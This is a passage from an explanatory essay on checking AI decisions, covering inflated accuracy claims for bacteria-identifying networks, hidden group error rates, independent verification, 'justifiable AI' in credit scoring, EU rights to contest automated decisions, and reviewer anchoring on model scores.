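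Error rates depend on the test, however. Gallardo García and colleagues cite two earlier projects that retrained MobileNetV2 to identify bacteria and reported accuracies of 94.22 and 95.09 percent. The photographs came from a single university collection in Krakow, with about 20 for each species, all taken with the same type of microscope and camera. A laboratory with different equipment might get worse results. Projects like these often enlarge a small collection by cutting many pictures from each photograph. If pictures from the same photograph end up in both the training and the test data, the measured accuracy will be too high.

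An average can also hide a much higher error rate for some people. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for the specific groups their systems are meant to be used on, but users don't normally see this technical documentation.

An error rate doesn't show whether the network is right in a particular case, so an independent check, which doesn't require understanding the network, is better where one exists. The technician can grow the bacteria and run standard tests, which take 36 to 48 hours, or use a mass spectrometer, which takes minutes but is expensive. A dermatologist can examine the mole.

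When a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so the decision can't be tested against the outcome. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that explanation methods are inadequate in credit scoring and that the law should ask for "justifiable AI" instead. A bank could justify a refusal by showing that the applicant's debts exceed a published limit, regardless of what happened inside the network. The applicant could dispute the figures or the limit, but not a bias that affects only which applications the bank examines closely.

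For many decisions made entirely by automated systems, EU privacy law gives people the right to have a human intervene, to state their view and to contest the result. The Court of Justice treats an explanation of the decision mainly as a way to help people use these rights, since they can't argue against reasons they don't know.

A reviewer who starts from the model's score may repeat its mistake. In the apartment experiments, people who had the formula priced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms less accurately than people who had no formula. Reviewers might do better if they judged the application before seeing the score, as participants did in the third experiment, though nobody has shown that the result carries over to loans.

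Appeals can also take too long to be useful. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025.
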